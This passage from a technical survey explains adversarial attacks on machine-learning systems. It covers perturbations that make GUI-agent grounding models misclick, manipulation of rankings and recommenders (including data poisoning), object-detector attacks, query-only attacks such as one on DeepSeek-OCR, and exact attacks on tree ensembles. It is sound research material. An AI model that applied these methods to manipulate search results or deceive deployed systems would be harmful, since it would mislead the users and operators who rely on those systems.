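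The attack depends heavily on access to the model. Perturbations made on OS-Atlas caused misclicks in 17.0% of UGround's tasks, and those made on UGround caused misclicks in 38.6% of OS-Atlas's tasks. The attack on internal representations transferred better from UGround to OS-Atlas, at 54.7%. Targeted attacks transferred in fewer than 9% of cases.

Compressing the altered screenshots as JPEG files cut the untargeted success rate to 19.6% on OS-Atlas and 16.8% on UGround, and the targeted success rate to below 5%. Ran and Zhao did not optimise the perturbations to survive compression, and they caution that the results do not show robustness against an attacker who does.

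## Ranking, retrieval and object detection

Errors near the top of a ranked list usually matter most, just as an error in the first digit of a click coordinate matters more than one in the last. The model gives each item a distance from the query, and sorting turns these distances into positions. An attacker can change the distances smoothly, but the damage depends on which items change places and where they are in the list.

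### Why sorting removes the gradient

An item's rank is one plus the number of items closer to the query. If three items are at distances 0.30, 0.34 and 0.50, moving the third to 0.35 leaves it in third place, but moving it to 0.33 puts it in second. Rank is therefore a step function, like the word error rate, and every measure calculated from ranks has the same zero gradient between steps.

*Optimization of Rank Losses for Image Retrieval* (2023) writes average precision as the mean, over all relevant items, of an item's rank among the relevant items divided by its rank in the whole list. The earlier list with relevant items in places 1 and 4 has an average precision of 0.75. Swapping the items in places 1 and 2 lowers it five times as much as swapping those in places 4 and 5, although the two swaps may need the same change in distance.

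Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) also gives more weight to the top of the list. If items are either relevant or not, a relevant item at position i contributes 1/log₂(i + 1), and the total is divided by the highest possible total. The example list has an NDCG of 0.88. The first swap lowers it to 0.65 and the second to 0.85, so the first lowers NDCG about eight times as much.

### Raising or lowering one item

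A seller might want a product to appear higher in an image search, or a competitor's product to appear lower. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, attacked networks that rank images by distance. To raise an item c for a set of queries, the attacker alters the picture of c and minimises

sum over queries q and items x of max(0, d(q, c) − d(q, x))

Each term is positive when x is ahead of c. To lower c, the attacker reverses the two distances.

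For a single query, this surrogate is consistent with the rank. The attacker changes only c, so all other distances stay fixed, and moving c closer to the query can never worsen c's rank. With several queries, a mismatch appears because the gradient weights each query by the number of items ahead of c. If 900 items are ahead of c for one query and 100 for another, the first query gets nine times the weight, even if a small step towards the second would overtake more items.

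The attacker can also alter the query picture, which changes every item's position in the ranking. The altered query may return unrelated products, so Zhou and colleagues add a second term that keeps the five most relevant other items near the top. They measure an item's position as a percentage of the list, with 0% at the top. The table gives average results for one item and one query on MNIST and on Stanford Online Products, a collection of product photographs from eBay.

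| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | Stanford Online Products, budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an item by altering it | 50% → 2.1% | 50% → 0.0% |
| Lower an item by altering it | 2.1% → 93.9% | 1.9% → 99.7% |
| Raise an item by altering the query | 50% → 6.3% | 50% → 4.8% |
| Lower an item by altering the query | 0.5% → 8.6% | 0.5% → 54.9% |

On the product photographs, a change of 1% of the pixel range was enough to move an item to either end of the list. Raising an item is harder with ten queries than with one because it has to be close to all ten, and with ten the MNIST attack raised an item only to 17.9% from the top.

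The weak MNIST result in the last row comes mostly from the term that protects the other items. Without that term, the attack lowered the chosen item to 94.1%, but the five items the term is meant to protect fell to 89.4% on average. Including the term makes the test more realistic if users would notice a list full of irrelevant results.

Zhou and colleagues also trained models on examples that push an item's vector as far as possible from its original position. On the product photographs, this limited the first attack to 7.5% at the smallest budget, but the attack still reached 0.1% at a budget of 0.06. The training also lowered the share of unaltered queries with a correct first result from 63.1% to 46.4%. The extended version, *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021), proposes a stronger defence that trains the model to keep matching and non-matching items apart under attack.

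In text search, a neural ranker scores each document against the query, and an attacker who edits one document leaves the other scores unchanged. As with a single altered picture, a higher score can only improve the document's rank. The difficulty is instead that words are discrete and the edited text must keep its meaning, as in attacks on translation.

*PRADA* (2022) introduced an attack that raises a document's ranking by replacing words with synonyms. According to *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (2023), the attack uses the size of the gradient to find the words that matter most, runs PGD on their vectors, and replaces the words one by one with synonyms close to the resulting vectors. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023) defines its budget as the maximum share of words that can be replaced, so a 5% budget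 allows ten replacements in a 200-word document.

*BERT Rankers are Brittle* (2022) inserts or replaces a few tokens at chosen positions to promote documents from the last 50 places or demote documents from the top 50. The attack targets either one query or a set of queries with the same tokens. *Led to Mislead* (2026) fine-tunes a language model on successful adversarial texts, then trains it further to prefer texts that rise in the ranking. It does not use the ranker's gradient, and the resulting texts transfer to other kinds of rankers, including ones built on language models.

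### Imposing an order

An attacker may care only about the order of a few products that already appear near the top. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, alter the query so that k chosen items appear in an order the attacker specifies. The order amounts to k(k − 1)/2 pairwise requirements, and the loss adds up the violations:

sum over pairs where a should precede b of max(0, d(q, a) − d(q, b))

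A second term keeps the chosen items near the top. The natural measure of success is Kendall's tau between the requested and actual orders. It averages about 0 before the attack if the requested order is random.

The loss can rise even when tau improves, because the loss adds up how far each pair is out of order, while tau depends only on how many pairs are out of order. Suppose the attacker wants the order C, B, A, from nearest to farthest. If A, B and C are at distances 0.40, 0.39 and 0.43, only B and A are in the right order, so tau is −0.33, but the loss is only 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07. If they are at 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30, only B and A are in the wrong order, so tau is 0.33, but the loss is higher, at 0.10.

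Some orders are also impossible to produce. If three items lie on a straight line in the model's vector space, no query can be farther from the middle item than from both of the others, so the middle item can't rank last of the three. An attack can therefore fall short of a tau of 1 even with a perfect optimiser.

The experiments included attacks on both the surrogate and tau itself. One attack ran 24 steps of PGD on the pairwise loss. Another had no access to gradients and estimated a direction from the values of tau for up to 1,000 altered queries. This second attack saw only the top 50 results and counted any pair with a missing item as wrong, so its figures can only understate the true tau. Each figure is an average over 10,000 attacks with a budget of 4/255.

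| Items to order | Fashion-MNIST, pairwise loss | Fashion-MNIST, tau | Products, pairwise loss | Products, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.412 | 0.407 | 0.448 | 0.287 |
| 10 | 0.282 | 0.397 | 0.348 | 0.298 |
| 25 | 0.108 | 0.214 | 0.169 | 0.130 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the attack with less access did better for 10 and 25 items. On the product photographs, having the gradient of the pairwise loss helped more than having direct access to tau. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the items in Fashion-MNIST lie so close together that even the smallest PGD step, 1/255, disrupts the whole list. The gradient-based attack's weaker result on Fashion-MNIST may therefore be due to the optimiser as much as to the loss.

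The term that keeps items near the top also has a large effect. Without it, the pairwise loss reached a tau of 0.932 for five product photographs, so about 97% of the pairs were in the requested order. (The paper gives the budget as 4/255 in one table, but another table suggests 2/255.) However, the five items had fallen from the top of the list to an average position of about 974, too low for shoppers to see them. The pairwise loss can track tau closely, but it achieves a much lower tau when the items also have to stay near the top.

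The attack on tau also worked against Bing's visual search, a commercial service, with 100 queries per picture and a budget of 8/255. The average tau was 0.452 for five items but only 0.001 for 25.

Image classifiers produce a ranked list as well, since they give every class a score. In *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, Zhang and Wu (2019) make a classifier return k chosen wrong labels as its top k, in a chosen order. They design a probability distribution that puts the chosen labels in the right order and takes account of how similar the labels are in meaning, then move the classifier's output towards it. A straightforward alternative is to extend Carlini and Wagner's margin loss to penalise scores that are out of order.

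This surrogate constrains the probabilities as well as their order. Suppose the designed distribution gives two target labels probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. An output of 0.9 and 0.06 can have the right order but is much farther from the design than an output of 0.35 and 0.37, which has the wrong order. The method still outperformed a modified Carlini–Wagner attack for five labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A fully specified target may be easier to optimise than a set of competing inequalities. *QuadAttack* (2023) instead treats the inequalities as constraints in a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem.

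### Ruining the whole list

When an attacker wants a search to return irrelevant results, the task loss is the ranking measure. Two papers published soon after Houdini describe attacks that target such a measure directly. Both attacks use a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that works on most query images.

*Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) targets NDCG. For pairs of items, the attack calculates how much the NDCG would change if the two swapped places. Each pair's gradient points in the direction that would swap them, and is scaled by the size of that change and by a smooth function of the gap between their distances. In the list with relevant items in places 1 and 4, the pair in places 1 and 2 would get about eight times the weight of the pair in places 4 and 5 if their gaps were equal.

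Houdini lacks this kind of weighting by damage when it has only one competitor. The weighting is still an approximation, because it considers one swap at a time and a single perturbation can reorder many items at once. Li and colleagues report that the perturbation at least halved mean average precision and the precision of the first ten results on photographs of buildings in Oxford and Paris.

*Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2019) targets average precision in person re-identification, the task of finding other pictures of the person in a query picture. It avoids sorting by dividing the range of distances into bins and counting each item partly towards the two nearest bins. With bins at 0.5 and 0.6, an item at distance 0.52 counts as 0.8 of an item in the first and 0.2 in the second. Moving it to 0.53 changes the shares to 0.7 and 0.3, so the counts change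 smoothly. The attack calculates precision at each bin instead of at each rank and minimises the average.

Their baseline pushes the picture towards the identity to which a classifier assigns the lowest probability. The table shows the percentage drop in mean average precision on DukeMTMC-reID, a set of surveillance pictures, for noise patterns made on a ResNet50 network with a budget of 10 brightness levels.

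| Loss | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | VGG16 | SENet154 | ShuffleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 84.4% | 29.8% | 38.2% | 30.5% | 31.0% |
| Average precision | 98.5% | 33.6% | 49.4% | 21.9% | 30.3% |
| Average precision and smoothness term | 92.1% | 76.0% | 81.5% | 71.3% | 71.7% |

Noise made with the classification loss left 15.6% of the original score on the network used to make it, while noise made with the loss built on average precision left 1.5%. An evaluator with only the first attack would have overestimated the remaining performance tenfold. Part of the gain probably comes from attacking distances rather than from using average precision. The baseline attacks a classifier's output, which retrieval does not use, while the new loss targets the distances that determine the ranking. Ding and colleagues found that other attacks on distances or similarities also generally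 did better than attacks on classification in the white-box setting.

Their loss is also computed on only a small sample of the list. Each step uses a batch of 32 pictures as both queries and search results, whereas the test uses thousands. Average precision does not decompose over items, so a perturbation that minimises it in small batches may not minimise it over the full list.

When Ding and colleagues tried the noise on other networks, the ranking loss's advantage shrank or disappeared, and on SENet154 the classification loss did more damage. Penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels in the altered image helped far more than the choice of ranking loss. As in segmentation, a loss closer to the evaluation measure helped against a known model but did not reliably help the attack transfer to others.

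### Smoothed ranks

A more common way to obtain a gradient from a rank is to replace each comparison by a sigmoid. If s is an item's score, with higher scores ranking first, the smoothed rank of item k is

1 + sum over other items j of 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_j − s_k)/T))

An item far ahead of k adds almost 1 to k's rank, an item far behind adds almost 0, and a tied item adds 1/2. The temperature T sets how gradually the contribution changes between 0 and 1. *Smooth-AP* (2020) uses these ranks to train image retrieval models. It explains that a low temperature approximates average precision more closely but leaves a gradient only for nearly tied items.

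Suppose the list with relevant items in places 1 and 4 has scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table uses smoothed comparisons between relevant and irrelevant items. The last two columns give the rate at which smoothed average precision falls for a very small decrease in the relevant item's score.

| Temperature | Smoothed average precision | Lowering the first relevant item | Lowering the second relevant item |
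|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.75 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At a temperature of 1, the smoothed measure is far from the true 0.75 and gives the two items almost equal influence. At 0.02, it is accurate and gives the first item about four times the influence of the second, close to the true ratio of five between the two swaps. At 0.001, it is even more accurate, but an attacker can't use it for the same reason they can't use the original measure. The right temperature depends on the gaps between scores, which change during the attack, so an attacker could start with a high temperature and gradually lower it.

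*Robust and Decomposable Average Precision for Image Retrieval* (2021) partly fixes the vanishing gradient for developers by replacing the flat part of the sigmoid with a straight line where an irrelevant item is far ahead of a relevant one. When an attacker starts from a good ranking, the irrelevant items are far behind the relevant ones. The curve is still flat there, so the attacker would need to put the straight line on that side instead.

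Some attackers have used this kind of smoothing against recommender systems. Most of these attacks are data poisoning, in which the attacker adds fake users to the training data instead of altering an input to a trained model. Their usual goal is a high hit ratio, the share of real users whose top N recommendations include a chosen item. A small rise in the item's score does not change this ratio unless it moves the item into someone's list.

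*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) replaces the hit ratio with a sum of sigmoids. For each user, the sum compares the chosen item's score with each top-N item's score, giving a smoothed rank within the list. A width parameter serves as the temperature. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) also states that the hit ratio has no usable gradient, and replaces it with a loss on the predicted scores.

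Work since 2025 still uses margins between item scores. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025) uses a Carlini–Wagner loss to raise the chosen item's score above that of the lowest item in each user's list, which is exactly the condition for a hit. But *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025) found that a loss of this type achieved a lower hit ratio in the top ten than its own objective, which promotes the chosen item together with items the user already likes. It describes overtaking the last item as too weak a constraint. The recommender has to be retrained on the poisoned data before the attack takes effect, and a narrow lead in the attacker's simulation may disappear during retraining.

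*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) reports NDCG for the promoted items to measure success. Differentiable versions of NDCG exist, but recent work on recommendation seems to use them only for training. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026), for example, replaces the sorted order with the probability that each item is in each position, to preserve accuracy while adjusting a recommender for fairness. *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (2025) points out that one list can have a higher NDCG than another overall but a lower NDCG for its first five positions. An attacker who smoothed NDCG over the whole list could therefore use the attack budget on positions that users never see.

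### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. Its usual measure is also called average precision, but the model's scores pass through several discrete steps before anyone can calculate it:

1. The network proposes many candidate boxes, each with a confidence score and class probabilities. YOLO-v3, a widely used detector, proposes 10,647 in the example that *Daedalus* (2019) gives.
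2. The detector discards boxes with low confidence.
3. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.
4. The evaluator matches the surviving boxes to the true ones. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with an unmatched true box of the same class reaches a limit, often 0.5.
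5. The evaluator sorts the boxes from all test images by confidence and calculates average precision for each class.

Shifting a predicted box by one pixel can decide the match in the fourth step. If the predicted and true boxes both measure 100 × 100 pixels and are offset horizontally by 33 pixels, their overlap is 6,700 pixels and their union is 13,300, a ratio of 0.504. At an offset of 34 pixels, the ratio falls to 0.493 and the detection counts as wrong.

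Non-maximum suppression can also undo an attack. Suppose two boxes on the same pedestrian have confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the detector keeps only the first. If the attacker lowers the first box's confidence to 0.1, the detector keeps the second instead and still finds the pedestrian. To make an object vanish, an attack has to lower the confidence of every candidate box that could replace the first, including those absent from the original output.

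*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes attacks that make objects vanish, change their labels or fabricate new ones. *Daedalus* fabricates objects by defeating suppression. One of its losses applies to the boxes of a chosen class and has two parts:

average of (confidence − 1)² + average overlap between pairs of boxes

A box's confidence here is its objectness score (how likely it is to contain any object) multiplied by its highest class probability. Minimising the loss makes the boxes confident and spreads them apart, so suppression no longer deletes them. Both parts of the loss are differentiable, and the attacker does not need to differentiate the suppression step.

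*Phantom Sponges* (2022) also floods the suppression step with boxes, but tries to preserve the original detections. Its loss increases the number of candidates, shrinks them so that they overlap less, and rewards overlap between the final boxes before and after the attack. The attack aims to create extra work for the detector, so average precision would be a poor measure of its success.

None of these losses includes average precision, and adding many false boxes does not necessarily lower it. Suppose a test set has two objects, which the detector finds with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. If an attack adds 100 false boxes at confidence 0.7, both correct boxes still rank first, and average precision stays at 1. If the false boxes have confidence 0.95, the precisions at the two correct boxes are 1/101 and 2/102, and average precision falls to about 0.015. The confidence term in *Daedalus* pushes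 false boxes towards the top of the ranking, so its loss matches average precision better than a loss that only counts boxes.

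## Attacks that use only the value of the loss

An attacker who sends a recording to a speech service can calculate the returned transcript's word error rate, even though that rate has no useful gradient. A zeroth-order attack compares loss values at nearby inputs and needs no surrogate loss. SegPAR's search over segmentation maps showed that an attacker can succeed without access to the model. However, nearby inputs often produce the same transcript, and then the comparison doesn't show which way to change the input.

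### The random-direction estimator

The attacker draws a random direction u, with one standard normal number for each pixel or audio sample, and measures the loss L at two opposite points. The estimate averages the result over several directions:

ĝ = average over u of [ (L(x + h·u) − L(x − h·u)) / (2h) ] · u

The smoothing radius h sets how far the probes are from x. The term points along u if the loss is higher at x + h·u, and the opposite way if it is lower. The attacker then uses ĝ in place of the gradient in PGD.

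For a loss with jumps, ĝ estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average of L(x + h·u) over random u. Like the probit loss, this average has a gradient even where L has none, because a small change in x changes the share of noisy inputs that land beyond a jump.

In the earlier example with "turn the lights off", the word error rate jumped from 0 to 0.25 at a noise volume of 0.3. At a volume of 0.2, the true slope is zero. With h = 0.1 and u = 1.2, the probes are at 0.32 and 0.08, so their error rates are 0.25 and 0, and this pair contributes 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5. With u = 0.5, the recognizer transcribes both probes correctly, so the pair contributes nothing. The average over all u is about 0.6, which tells the attacker that more noise raises the error rate.

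In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) derive the same estimator from natural evolution strategies (NES). NES maximises the expected loss over random points around x. When these points are normally distributed, this expectation is the smoothed loss. Sampling in opposite pairs reduces the estimator's variance without changing its average. Simultaneous perturbation (SPSA), an older method by Spall, also changes all inputs at once, but usually draws each entry of u as +1 or −1.

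### Flat stretches of the loss

In a ten-word sentence, each word error adds 0.1 to the error rate, so a pair of probes contributes to the estimate only if their transcripts contain different numbers of errors.

Random noise is an inefficient way to cause such a difference. Suppose a recording has 64,000 samples, or four seconds of audio, and each sample has the same small, linear effect on the margin between the correct text and one competitor. The best perturbation closes the margin by changing every sample by one unit in the right direction. The effects of random one-unit changes mostly cancel, so their typical total is only 253 times the effect of a single change, 253 being the square root of 64,000. At h = 84 units, there is only a 0.27% chance that one of a pair of probes produces the competitor. The chance reaches 32% at h = 253 units, but the noise is then far louder than the best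 perturbation. A real sentence has many competitors, so some word may change at a lower noise level, but the random effects still mostly cancel.

Wide probes can smooth away narrow peaks in the loss. Suppose the error rate is 0.9 for noise volumes from 0.50 to 0.52, and 0.3 over a broad range elsewhere. With h = 0.1, the narrow range adds at most 0.07 to the smoothed loss, while the broad one can add almost 0.3. The attacker would move towards the broad range and miss the larger error.

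Replacing the word error rate with the character error rate makes the steps in the loss smaller, but it doesn't help when both transcripts are identical. If the service also returns probabilities, the attacker gets a signal even then. Ilyas and colleagues measured how much this extra information helps in targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation budget of 0.05.

| What the attacker receives | Success rate | Median queries |
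|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When a service returns ranked labels without probabilities, one attack replaces the missing probability with an average score over copies of the image with random noise added. If the service lists k labels, each copy scores k minus the rank of the target label. The attack starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original, because starting from the original would usually give every noisy copy the same score.

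### How the number of inputs affects the estimate

Estimating a gradient by changing one pixel value at a time takes two queries per value, or about 300,000 for a 224 × 224 colour image. The random-direction estimator uses two queries per direction, regardless of image size. But each direction also contains random components unrelated to the gradient, and these grow with the number of inputs d.

For a smooth loss and q random directions, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is about √(q/(q + d)). The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

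| Colour image | Number of inputs | Cosine with 4 directions | Directions needed for a cosine of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.036 | 31 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.005 | 1,520 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 3,145,728 | 0.001 | 31,775 |

An attack can use the same number of queries per step as the number of input dimensions grows, but each step then becomes less useful. To keep the gradient estimate equally accurate, the attacker needs queries in proportion to the number of dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues give a bound in which the number of samples does not depend on the image size, but it applies to the length of the estimate, and an estimate of the right length can still be almost at right angles to the gradient.

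An attack can succeed even when the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is far below 1, because many models fail well before the attacker finds the best perturbation. The classifier that Ilyas and colleagues attacked takes 299 × 299 colour images, or 268,203 input values. Even if their median attack had used all 11,550 of its queries to estimate a single gradient, the cosine would have been only about 0.15.

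### An attack on DeepSeek-OCR

DeepSeek-OCR is a model that reads a picture of a document and writes out its text. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attack it using only the returned text. They measure the similarity of two strings a and b by

ρ(a, b) = 2M / (length of a + length of b)

M is the total length of the matching blocks of text. To find them, the method takes the longest common block, then repeats the search on the text to its left and right. For "turn the lights off" and "turn the light of", the blocks are "turn the light" and " of", including the space. They total 17 characters, so ρ is 34/36 ≈ 0.94.

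The untargeted attack minimises the similarity between the new output and the output for the unaltered page. The targeted attack minimises 1 − ρ, where ρ is the similarity between the new output and a text the attacker chose. Each step makes eight queries, two for each of four random directions, and one more to check the result. With 20 steps and one query for the unaltered page, the attack makes at most 181 queries.

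Sun and colleagues state that the number of queries does not depend on the image size, but the same number of queries gives a less accurate gradient estimate on a larger image. On a 1,024 × 1,024 page, the estimate from all 80 directions together would have a cosine of only about 0.005 with the true gradient, even for a smooth loss with a constant gradient.

Saving the page as an image file creates another region where small changes to the page leave the loss unchanged. Before the model reads a page, the system rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels and compresses the image as a JPEG. Sun and colleagues considered smoothing radii of 0.0001, 1, 2 and 4 levels. At the smallest radius, rounding would turn both probes back into the unaltered page on the first step, so the gradient estimate would be zero.

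The optimiser also leaves little room for gradual search. Sun and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.03, so the first step changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient estimate by about 0.03. They allowed each pixel to change by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, so a single step based on four random directions almost reaches the limit.

In the pilot, the untargeted attack counted as successful if ρ fell to 0.05 or less. None of the nine completed pages met this threshold. The pilot's targeted runs did not change the model's output.

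The threshold is strict, since a page with half its text wrong would still count as a failed attack. The rule for targeted attacks is even stricter, because the loss must fall to 5% of its starting value. If the attacker wants to change four characters on a page of 1,000, the loss starts at 0.004 and has to reach 0.0002. One remaining wrong character gives a loss of 0.001, so only an exact match would succeed.

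On a demonstration page outside the pilot, the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated itself, and ρ fell to 0.057. The added length would have lowered ρ to 0.44 if all the original text had survived, but only about 1,000 characters matched. In a targeted run on another demonstration page, the model never wrote the requested phrase, but its output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters.

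Sun and colleagues had not yet run their comparisons with random noise, JPEG compression and SPSA, or measured how much the model's output varies when they submit the same page repeatedly. The demonstration so far shows that a small change can make the model fail badly, but not that the optimisation caused the failure. They present the work as a test of the method and do not claim that the attack works in general.

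### Attacks that see only a label

When a classifier returns only a label, the attacker's loss is flat almost everywhere. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, avoid the flat regions by working at the boundary between right and wrong answers, where a small change in any direction is likely to matter. Their attack, HopSkipJump, starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as the original mixed with heavy noise, and repeats three steps:

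1. Search along the line between the current image and the original, halving the interval each time, until the image is just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Send random probes around this point. Give each probe direction a value of +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, subtract the average value, and add up the directions with these weights.
3. Move in the resulting direction, away from the boundary, and halve the step if the label becomes correct again.

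The sum in the second step approximates the direction in which the margin falls fastest. The theoretical bound on its bias contains d²δ², where d is the number of inputs and δ is the distance of the probes. Chen and colleagues therefore shrink δ in proportion to 1/d to control this error. The boundary search must also become more precise, because otherwise all the probes would land on the same side of the boundary.

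The table gives the median Euclidean size of the perturbations HopSkipJump found for two ResNet classifiers. The last column gives the average size for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the model's gradients.

| Dataset and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | not given |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
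| ImageNet, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 | not given |
| ImageNet, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 | 0.96 |

On the small CIFAR-10 images, the attack that used only labels eventually did about as well as attacks that used gradients. On ImageNet, its targeted perturbation was still 11 times as large as theirs after 20,000 queries, and it had not converged after 25,000. Chen and colleagues suspect that the input dimension and the smoothness of the decision boundary determine how many queries the attack needs.

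HopSkipJump needs only a yes-or-no answer, and an attacker can get one from a transcript by checking whether its word error rate is above 50%. The attack could then start from a very noisy recording and reduce the noise while the answer stays yes. It would look for the smallest perturbation that causes a chosen amount of damage, instead of the most damage within a fixed limit on perturbation size. Sun and colleagues argue that attacks of this kind do not apply to text because a returned string has no decision boundary, but they did not test an error-rate threshold. Models that sample their output at random would make the search harder, because one unlucky answer can send it the wrong way. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to classifiers with random outputs.

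Other label-only attacks move every pixel by the same amount r, either up or down, and search for the pattern of signs that changes the label at the smallest r. The smallest r that works for a pattern varies continuously even though the label does not, so the attacker can tell whether a new pattern is better. RayS starts by moving all pixels up. It then flips the signs in halves of the image, then in quarters and smaller parts, and keeps each flip that reduces r.

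*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how hard the search would be with random patterns. For a CIFAR-10 image, its bound guarantees a 50% chance of finding a pattern with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient after about 15 trillion tries. The bound is loose, and a normal approximation gives about 46 million tries if all pixels matter equally. On a smooth loss, the random-direction estimator would reach the same cosine with about 31 directions, because it combines the results of all its probes instead of keeping only the best one.

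DPAttack begins with a pattern based on the frequencies in the unaltered image, which requires no queries. It then flips whole runs of neighbouring pixels with the same sign. For an ImageNet picture, this reduces the search from about 150,000 signs to between 6,000 and 20,000 runs. The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks on 200 images with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 0.05. ADBA is an earlier method that compares sign patterns in pairs.

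| Largest number of queries | HopSkipJump | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% |

The advantage over ADBA is large at 50 queries and small from 200 onwards, so most of it comes from a better start. The figures for HopSkipJump are doubtful because Chen and colleagues reported a median largest pixel change of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a ResNet-50, so more than half of their attacks were well within the budget of 0.05. The difference may come from the implementation or the settings.

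On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries, and ADBA succeeded on 45.0%. Liu and colleagues also tested both attacks on models with structured outputs, using at most 50 queries. DPAttack succeeded in 39.5% of cases on an object detector and 33.5% on a segmentation model, compared with 17.0% and 4.5% for ADBA. These rates count each image as a success or a failure, so they don't show how far average precision or mIoU fell.

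### Greedy and evolutionary search

Text and other discrete inputs can't be changed in small steps, so an attacker can use a greedy search, which tries every allowed single change, keeps the most harmful one and repeats. If a sentence has 20 words with ten synonyms each, a round takes 200 queries. Three rounds take about 600, compared with 1.14 million for trying every combination of three replacements.

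Greedy search can also face a flat loss. Suppose replacing either of two words leaves a translation intact, but replacing both ruins it. Every single-word change then gives the same loss, so the search has no basis for choosing either word first.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of altered inputs. It makes random changes to them, sometimes combines two, and favours those with the highest loss. A candidate that does no damage yet can survive long enough for a later change to make it harmful. The method needs only a ranking of the candidates, so it works with any task loss, although ties slow it down. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared three such methods on image classifiers. All three fooled most of the networks easily, but in harder settings they differed in success rate and number of queries.

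Xu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to produce malicious PDF files that evade detection. When such a search fails, the attacker does not know whether the model is robust or the search was too short.

### Exact attacks on decision trees

For models built from decision trees, an attacker can sometimes find the smallest successful change and prove it is the smallest. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a pixel is darker than some threshold, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble adds the numbers from many trees, and the sign of the total determines the class. The total stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, so even the score function has no useful gradient.

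Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turn the attack into a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. One of their examples is a single tree with two inputs, which start at x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 3:

| Condition on x₀ | Condition on x₁ | Value of the leaf |
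|---|---|---|
| x₀ < 1 | any | −2 |
| 1 ≤ x₀ < 2 | any | 1 |
| x₀ ≥ 2 | x₁ < 1 | −1 |
| x₀ ≥ 2 | x₁ ≥ 1 | 2 |

The tree initially returns −2, and the attacker wants a value of at least 0. The program has a variable for each question, equal to 1 if the answer is yes, and a variable l for each leaf, equal to 1 if the input reaches it. Its constraints include

l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1  and  −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0

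The equation selects exactly one leaf, and the inequality requires the new class. Further constraints link the leaves to the answers and rule out contradictions, such as x₀ being below 1 but not below 2. The objective is the total penalty for changing the answers. Here the optimal solution moves x₀ from 0 to 1, which reaches the leaf with value 1. The other way to change the class is to move x₀ to 2, which is twice as far.

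A thousand trees have too many combinations of leaves to list. The solver first lets the whole-number variables take fractional values, which gives a lower limit on the size of the change. It then splits the problem into cases and discards any case whose lower limit is above the size of the best change found so far. Once no cases remain, the best change found is the smallest possible. As *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out, if the solver proves that the constraints have no solution, no adversarial example exists.

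The search can still take exponentially long. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding any input with a positive total is NP-complete, by translating the satisfiability problem into trees. For a formula with 13 clauses, each clause becomes a tree that returns 1 when the clause is true and −13 when it is false. The total is 13 if every clause is true and at most −1 otherwise, so any input with a positive total satisfies the formula.

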